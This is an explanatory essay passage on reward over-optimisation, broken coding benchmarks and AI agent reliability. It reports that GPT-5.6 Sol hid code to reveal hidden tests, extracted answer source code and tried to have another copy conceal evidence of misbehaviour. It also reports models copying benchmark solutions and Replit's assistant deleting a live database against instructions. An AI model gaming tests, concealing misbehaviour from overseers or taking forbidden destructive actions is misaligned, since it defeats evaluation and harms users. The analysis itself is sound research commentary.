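At a radius of 0.2, *c* is 0.028 and *g* is 0.217. With *k* = 1, the break-even probability of the large shift is 0.028 / 0.245, or 11.4%. Someone who thought the shift had a 20% chance should therefore choose protection, but not someone who thought it had a 5% chance.

These percentages are rough because the table averages only three training runs, and their results varied widely. The unprotected agents' ordinary return was 0.366 with a spread of 0.444, so a difference of 0.028 could easily be chance. The gain after the shift is clearer but also uncertain. In the paper's main experiment, protection with a radius of 0.3 lowered the ordinary return from 0.392 to 0.338 and raised the shifted return from 0.063 to 0.277, which puts the break-even probability at 20%.

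How much a failure matters has a much larger effect than the choice between these two experiments:

| Importance of losses after a shift (*k*) | Break-even, radius 0.2 | Break-even, main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 72% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.13% | 0.25% |

If failures after a shift are a hundred times as important, protection is worthwhile even when the shift is quite unlikely. If they hardly matter, as with poor film recommendations, a designer can reasonably do without it. This supports a balance that depends on the application, and giving particular values for *q* and *k* makes that position specific enough to dispute.

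Using a single probability also simplifies the designer's problem, because the effect of protection depends on the size of the shift. In the main experiment, protected agents did worse than unprotected ones when the shift was very small, and about equally well at a shift of 0.1. A fuller calculation would weight each size of shift by its probability and account for losses that carry over, as in the repeated bets discussed earlier.

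The same calculation applies to image classifiers if *q* is the share of images that someone attacks. With equal stakes, the TRADES network on RobustBench is better than the ordinary one if attackers disturb more than 16% of images. For the best network in 2026, that threshold is 1.5%, or about 4% if an ordinary network with the same resources could reach 97% standard accuracy. So research has greatly reduced the accuracy lost to this kind of protection, but not the computing it requires.

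But a designer can't treat the rate of attacks, *q*, as fixed. People who want to get past a spam filter or a filter on a language model will send more of whatever works, whereas a hospital's choice of scanner doesn't depend on how well a classifier handles it. So a low rate of attacks on a system that nobody has yet learned to fool is weak evidence that the system doesn't need protection.

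## What happens when a stand-in for the goal is optimised too hard

Most objectives are *proxies*, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. For example, passing tests stands in for working software, and a predicted rating stands in for a helpful answer. Optimising a proxy can exploit its errors, because the process searches for high scores and some high scores are mistakes. This needs no attacker, but it resembles how an attacker who tries enough images will eventually find some that a classifier gets wrong. *Over-optimisation* means pushing a proxy so far that the real goal gets worse while the proxy still improves. Researchers often call this *reward hacking*, especially when a system exploits a particular flaw in the scoring.

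### The best of many scores

Suppose a language model writes *n* answers to a question and a scoring program picks the one with the highest score. This is best-of-*n* sampling. Let the quality of the answers follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let the scorer add an independent bell-shaped error. If σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error, an answer with a given score has an expected quality of

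$$\text{score}\times\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

If quality and error vary equally across answers, half of the winner's score is error on average. With 100 answers, the winner scores 3.55 on average, but its quality is 1.77. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

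A wider search still helps with this scorer, though quality rises less than the scores do. Quality starts to fall only if the scorer makes a different kind of error. For example, a second scorer might judge 99% of answers perfectly but give 10 points to the other 1%, which are long, confident answers of average quality.

| Answers to choose from | Quality of winner, noisy scorer | Quality of winner, scorer with a blind spot |
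|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The scorer with the blind spot is the better of the two at choosing among ten answers, but it is useless for choosing among a thousand, because a thousand answers will almost certainly include at least one that it overrates. A developer who checked it on 30 random answers would find nothing wrong 74% of the time.

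### Measuring the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to raise the scores of a language model's answers. Asking people about every answer would show whether quality was improving, but would cost too much.

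The researchers therefore replaced the human labellers with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every answer with the same probability as before and grows as the probabilities change. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold scores:

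$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The coefficient α describes how much each unit of distance improves the answers at first, and β how quickly that benefit declines. The values of α and β depend on both the method and the proxy.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-*n* curve looks like this:

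| Distance *d* | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 0 |

The peak is at α/2β, which is a distance of 5. At 10 the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimisation. These coefficients are only illustrative. Reaching a distance of 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, a distance of about 3.2. With β = 0.2, the peak would come at 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, so checking it at 60,000 tested its accuracy well beyond that data.

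The reinforcement-learning curve bends more gently. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. Reinforcement learning also produces a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

Larger proxies had a lower β. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to noise, as with the first scorer above, but they think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

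The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it is also a weakness. Both reward models are neural networks of the same type and may share errors. The set-up also leaves out the gap between what people choose when labelling answers and what they want, so over-optimisation against human preferences could be worse than in the experiment.

### How far to optimise with the data available

Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

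For best-of-*n* and several related methods, Khalaf and colleagues proved that, as optimisation increases, true quality can only rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who finds a peak therefore needn't worry about a higher one further on. They describe reward hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows steady improvement.

The best method also depends on how developers define success. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measured win rate, the share of comparisons in which one answer beats another, instead of the average true score. They found that best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n* is optimal by this measure but remains open to reward hacking. They also propose a variant that provably removes the hacking while remaining statistically optimal.

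Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}.$$

When *K* is small, the gain is limited by how far the model may move. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, the gain is limited by how much the comparisons reveal about what people want, and further optimisation can't increase it. In the theory, the gain from a well-designed proxy then levels off, but a real proxy may start to mislead. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

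Ignoring constants, 3,000 comparisons justify a KL divergence of about 8 and 300,000 justify about 12.6. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the achievable gain by only about 25%.

### When passing the test is the proxy

A coding agent usually gets credit when its program passes a set of tests, but passing them is only a proxy for doing what someone wanted. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates the abilities of AI models, published an attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

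| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Excluding those attempts also affects METR's estimate, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to it.

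METR considers none of the three figures robust. Based partly on benchmark results OpenAI shared, it thinks the model's real abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions. The post doesn't establish what made the model cheat, and METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often cheating happens. But a model that developers had trained to pass tests by any available means would behave in much the same way.

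Faulty tests can also inflate scores. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects, and a model must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Over six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out why, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Of these, 59.4% had serious faults. Some tests required a specific function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for.

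That makes 82 faulty problems, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. To do much better, it would need information that the problems don't state. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all had such information and could reproduce official fixes or exact details of problems from memory. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

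OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. Within eight months, scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that an automated review found 27.4% of the tasks broken and human engineers found 34.1% broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

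If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 72.6 points, so at least 7.7 points of the 80.3% score came from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 14.4 points. Some broken tasks had such weak tests that an incomplete fix could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

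The faulty tasks mattered less when models scored 23%, because many sound tasks were still unsolved and a better model could score higher by solving them. When scores are near 80%, a developer who picks the highest-scoring model may mostly be picking the one that does best on faulty tasks.

Protecting a model against disturbances does not correct a wrong objective. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, distinguishes a system that breaks down in a new situation from one that stays competent but pursues the wrong aim. The competent one can be more dangerous, so making a system's abilities more robust is an improvement only if its aim is robust too. *The Hammer and the Nuke* makes the related point that even an agent that never tampers with its own reward signal still optimises a proxy.

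### Holding back the search

The simplest remedy is to stop early. On the best-of-*n* curve above, stopping at 2.5 instead of at the peak of 5 loses a quarter of the possible gain, and overshooting to 7.5 loses just as much. Because stopping early also saves computing, a developer who is unsure where the peak lies has good reason to stop a little short. But finding the peak requires some true scores, as does the tuning method that Khalaf and colleagues propose. Early stopping also works badly if the peak comes at different points for different kinds of question, or if quality falls from the start.

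Developers can also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the one they started with. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy score}]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this gave a higher proxy score at a given distance but no measurable improvement in the gold score, so it worked much like stopping early. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

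The penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a model can then reach any average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, with no gain in true quality. Suppose the reference model gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the proxy mistakenly gives that answer 10,000 points. A new model that gives this answer once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by about 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.006, about a thirtieth of the divergence produced by choosing the better of two answers. With a heavy tail, there is always a rarer and more extreme error that would raise the score more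 for the same divergence.

Kwa and colleagues showed that relaxing the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors have a light tail and are independent of quality, and if quality has a light tail and no upper bound. The two open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails. But Gao and colleagues still observed a decline, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this was because the errors weren't independent of quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the proxy makes errors only on mediocre answers. Outstanding answers are much rarer than overrated mediocre ones, so almost all very high scores go to mediocre answers, and selecting harder can't raise quality beyond the mediocre range.

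This doesn't mean dependence is usually harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found that dependence did not change the nature of the effect when both quality and error had light tails. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if true quality has a heavier tail than the errors, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as the errors' tail gets heavier.

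Capping the proxy score removes extreme errors, but it also removes information about extreme outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a moderate one if the cap made them count the same.

Another remedy is to use several reward models and trust an answer only if they all rate it highly. If two reward models each had an independent 1% blind spot like the one in the first example, they would both overrate only one answer in 10,000. A developer could then search hundreds of answers fairly safely. But if both had learned the same mistake from the same labels, the second would not help. Requiring high scores from every model also rejects good answers that only one of them undervalues. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites experiments in which combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not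 eliminate it. The paper's own method uses a single reward model, leaves it unchanged, and applies pessimism only when choosing among the *n* answers.

### Choosing at random among good options

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring share of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The options come from a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. Picking from the top 10% makes any option at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected unmeasured damage is also at most ten times as high. If a person's ordinary actions cause £1 of unmeasured damage on average, the limit is £10 for the top 10% and £100 for the top 1%.

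Best-of-10 has the same limit, because ten draws make an option at most ten times as likely to appear. But if scores follow a standard bell curve, the winner of ten draws scores 1.54 on average, while a random pick from the top 10% scores 1.75. This fits a theorem of Taylor's, explained in *When to use quantilization*, that picking at random from the top fraction gives the highest possible expected proxy score for a given limit on how much more likely any option can become.

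With the 1% blind spot from the first example, the methods compare as follows.

| Rule | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Best of 25 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Random pick from top 10% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Random pick from top 1% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

Here 25 is close to the best possible *n*. Picking from the top 10% gives up almost three-quarters of the highest available score but produces better answers than any rule in the table. Picking from the top 1% fails because overrated answers make up that whole group. A quantilizer is therefore safe only if bad options with high scores are rare compared with *q*, and a designer may not know whether they are.

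MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions in the base distribution often have very high or very low value. *When to use quantilization* notes that the guarantee covers hidden harms but not hidden benefits. If ordinary actions have large benefits that the proxy leaves out, a quantilizer may stop taking them, and the guarantee then holds only if the system copies the base distribution. If the possible harm is limited, choosing the highest-scoring option may be better.

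### Whether a better proxy is the cure

All these remedies leave the faulty proxy in place. A better proxy raises the highest quality that optimisation can reach, while stopping early can only bring a developer to the existing peak. On the best-of-*n* curve, the peak gain is α²/4β, so halving β doubles it. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) claims that only better proxies help and that stronger optimisation does not. That claim is stronger than the paper's own formula supports, because in the formula a fixed share of each increase in score is genuine.

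Better proxies need far more data and still have flaws. Under the formula of Aouad and colleagues, once data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. *SpecBench* (2026), which studies reward hacking in coding agents, cites a proof that almost every proxy is hackable, meaning that a higher score on it can come with worse performance on the real goal.

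Coding benchmarks show how this can happen. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to produce the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. It later recommended SWE-Bench Pro because that benchmark seemed less contaminated. Each benchmark was meant to fix problems with the previous one, and each stopped being a good guide as scores rose. OpenAI notes that AI models now make faults in benchmarks easier to find, so future proxies may last longer, but the models being tested are also improving.

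Limited optimisation and better proxies work well together. A developer can optimise a little, collect fresh human judgements on the new answers, retrain the proxy and continue. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning peaks at a gain of 1.36. If the developer covers the same distance in two rounds and retrains the proxy between them, the formula gives 2.30. This calculation follows one by Gao and colleagues and assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances from each round can be added together. The calculation can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

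One way to improve a coding proxy is to count cheating as failure, as METR normally does. Using that rule in training would discourage cheating that a detector catches but reward cheating that it misses. *SpecBench* cites an experiment in which cheating in 1% of fine-tuning examples primed a model for severe reward hacking in later reinforcement learning. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

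For this reason, METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so visible, and says it could become more worried if future models showed much less. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. OpenAI could probably train the model to produce cleaner-looking reasoning, but that reasoning would be less useful to METR and to OpenAI's own monitors.

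## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even a score that measures exactly what a user wants can mislead, because it averages over many attempts. This matters most for AI agents, which use software tools to do things such as search the web, edit files or change a booking, and can solve a task once but fail when given it again.

### Two agents that score 90%

Suppose two agents both average 90% on a set of tasks. Agent A has a 90% chance of solving any task each time it tries. Agent B always solves the same 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest. If an agent solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, its chances of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, and of succeeding in all *k*, are

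$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \text{pass}^k=p^k.$$

With eight attempts at every task, the two agents compare as follows.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Success in all eight | 43% | 90% |

A buyer who knows only that an agent averages 90% can't tell where it falls between 43% and 90% on the last row.

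Which agent is better depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. A programmer with a good test can run agent A again whenever the test fails, and a second attempt raises its success rate to 99%, whereas running agent B again doesn't help. But a customer who asks an airline's agent about a refund gets one answer and can't easily check it. Agent B is better there, because the airline can find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to its staff. Variation can also be useful in itself, for example in a brainstorming tool that is meant to produce different ideas each time.

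### How errors build up over a long task

Most agent tasks take many steps. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *r*, and any error ruins the task, the whole task succeeds with probability *rⁿ*. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. A test of single steps would put these two agents less than one percentage point apart.

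The calculation underestimates how often an agent that checks its own work will succeed. If an agent with 99% success per step notices nine out of ten of its errors and redoes those steps once, its failure rate per step drops from 1% to about 0.11%. It then completes the 100-step task 90% of the time, although it is no more likely to get a step right on the first try.

Recovery only works if the second attempt can go differently. If half of the errors that the agent notices recur on every retry, the success rate is 57%. Some actions also don't allow a second attempt. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

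### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures, in four groups, to find out whether reliability has kept up with accuracy. They borrowed ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs reach the same result, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same |
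| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for the tasks it solves |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how harmful the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

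Each model tried every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, or changed details such as field names and time formats. Where possible, they switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' word choice. Results still varied between runs, partly because rounding varies slightly with how busy the servers are.

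Outcome consistency is the measure closest to success in all *k* tries. If an agent solves task *t* in a share *p̂ₜ* of its runs, its score over *T* tasks is

$$1-\frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs or fails it in all five. If one run differs from the other four, the task scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. With many runs, agent A would score 0.64 and agent B would score 1. Using only five runs tends to make scores slightly too high. An agent that tossed a coin on each run of every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

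### What the agents got right and wrong

Outcome consistency was low in all the models. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported a range of 30% to 75% in a post on the February 2026 version of the study, which covered 14 models. The researchers later acknowledged a calculation error in that version, so the range is only a rough guide. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Their costs also varied a lot, especially on GAIA, which makes budgeting difficult even when the answers are right.

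In the robustness tests, most models coped well with crashed tools and rearranged data, yet some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. On τ-bench, the leading models mostly coped with the new wording, perhaps because an airline agent has only a few valid actions. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search, and later steps build on the mistake. The models' good scores for changed data may also overstate their robustness, since the tests didn't include a new version of a tool or a redesigned database.

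To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task how confident it was. Newer models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to their real success rate. But an agent that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Models had generally become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on τ-bench, but not on GAIA. Even on τ-bench, most models did this no better than chance.

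Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation in the airline tasks. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, so an agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, the same as an agent that commits the worst kind (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement.

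### Reliability that lags behind accuracy

Over the 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but the gain in reliability was again smaller than the gain in accuracy.

Larger models tended to be better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but they were often less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a task in more ways, so its runs differ more.

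The slow progress over time may partly reflect how consistency is scored. A small model that fails a hard task five times out of five gets a perfect 1 for consistency. A larger model that solves the same task three times out of five gets 0.04, though most users would prefer it. Consistency can therefore fall as models go from nearly always failing to sometimes succeeding, and it has to rise again as they approach 100% success. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about some models' higher consistency on harder tasks. This effect doesn't explain the poor results on rewording or on telling right answers from wrong ones.

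The study is also limited to two sets of tasks, one of them very small, and it ran each with a single agent program around the models. Another language model judged the safety violations. Faulty tasks can distort reliability scores as well as accuracy. When the researchers removed the 24 faulty airline tasks, predictability improved for almost all agents, but consistency did not reliably improve. Predictability improved because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

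### Variation that begins in training

Like repeated runs of one agent, the random seed used in training is a source of luck, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 image classifiers. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, repeated each of 186 experiments with 100 seeds, for 18,600 training runs in all. They used image classifiers and programs that forecast time series, not agents.

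Among the image classifiers, a model's average performance across seeds was unrelated to how much its results varied, and among the forecasting models the correlation was only moderate. Larger models were not systematically more robust to the choice of seed. The forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad results as the image classifiers. A buyer receives only one trained network, and a good published average over several seeds doesn't guarantee that this network is a good one. A developer who retrains it on new data faces the same risk again.

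### The 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* offers a different view of reliability, based on the length of the tasks that agents can complete. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on every task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

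$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success four times out of five.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
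| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 06 min | At least 5.2 |

The first three rows come from METR's original set of tasks, and the last comes from a larger set that METR adopted in January 2026. A forum post by tdko lists the figures for o3 and GPT-5. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes. At the time, agents seemed to be learning to do longer tasks without becoming more dependable on shorter ones, but Claude Mythos Preview then raised the 80% horizon almost sevenfold.

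Even an 80% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. If the curve still held at 99%, the horizon would be about seven seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most about four minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Neither horizon shows directly whether an agent succeeds every time. GPT-5 solved about two-thirds of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours at least once, but only about one-third every time. This places it between agents A and B, which its horizon of about two hours doesn't show. An agent could also raise its 80% horizon by learning to solve new tasks, without becoming more consistent on the ones it only sometimes solves.

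### What the horizons leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, can be marked by a program, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR timed on them had little background on each project, so a two-hour task takes a new contractor two hours, not someone who knows the code. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving, because an agent's abilities vary so much between kinds of task.

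The tasks are also too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. According to Understanding AI, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The choice of tasks affects the estimates too. When METR (2026) switched to the larger set, its estimate of the 50% horizon rose 55% for GPT-5 but only 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. A model's horizon can also depend heavily on whether METR counts cheating as success.

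Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, but that difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The first three models in the table have 80% horizons within the range where difficulty barely changes and 50% horizons above it, so the ratio between each model's two horizons is hard to interpret.

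The shape of the curve may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon stalled. In a forum discussion of that result, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, one participant noted that some models succeed more often on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. This pattern flattens the curve, and a flatter curve gives a shorter 80% horizon for the same 50% horizon. Better results on long tasks could therefore keep a model's 80% horizon short even if the model is no worse on short tasks.

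### Whether capability brings reliability with it

The performance-first view has a good case here. Between o3 and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart about 13 months later, the 50% horizon grew at least tenfold and the 80% horizon about ninefold, though the change of tasks inflates both figures somewhat. METR describes the two trends as very similar and expects the same at higher success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Agents seem to complete longer tasks partly because they have become better at noticing and fixing their own errors.

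This progress may still be too slow for some uses. On METR's curve, a model with time horizon *h* fails short tasks of length *t* at a rate of roughly (*t*/*h*)^β, where β is the steepness of the curve. If β stays the same, cutting failures to a tenth requires multiplying the horizon by 10^(1/β), which is about 51 for Claude Opus 4.5 and at least 15 for Claude Mythos Preview. If horizons double every four months, the faster of two rates METR has given, each tenfold reduction in failures would take nearly two years on the first curve and at least 16 months on the second.

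For a task that takes a person ten minutes, the curves predict that Claude Opus 4.5 fails 12% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview at least 2% of the time, which is a big improvement in a few months. Going from 2% to 0.1% would take at least another 20 months or so. These figures give only a rough idea of the pace, because they come from the part of the curves where METR has the least data.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan find that a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they doubt progress will stay linear, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. They think unpredictable errors would stop mattering for high-stakes unsupervised work once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that. They concede that a perfectly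 accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder.

More capable models do the same tasks more reliably, but users also move on to harder tasks, which may explain why both sides can find support in the data. Someone who keeps giving an agent the same ten-minute task should see it fail less often with each new model, while someone who gives each new model the longest task it can manage half the time will always see it fail half the time.

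### Evidence from real work

Figures from inside AI companies show lower performance than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, agents still failed more than half of the shorter tasks, months after METR had put one model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

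Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. This variation is mildly good news for users, because a failure rate that depends on the kind of task is easier to plan around than a uniform one.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a program can mark. His point about tidy tasks is convincing and agrees with METR's own findings. The growth rate is weaker evidence, because it covers four months at one company, whose researchers may have been giving agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

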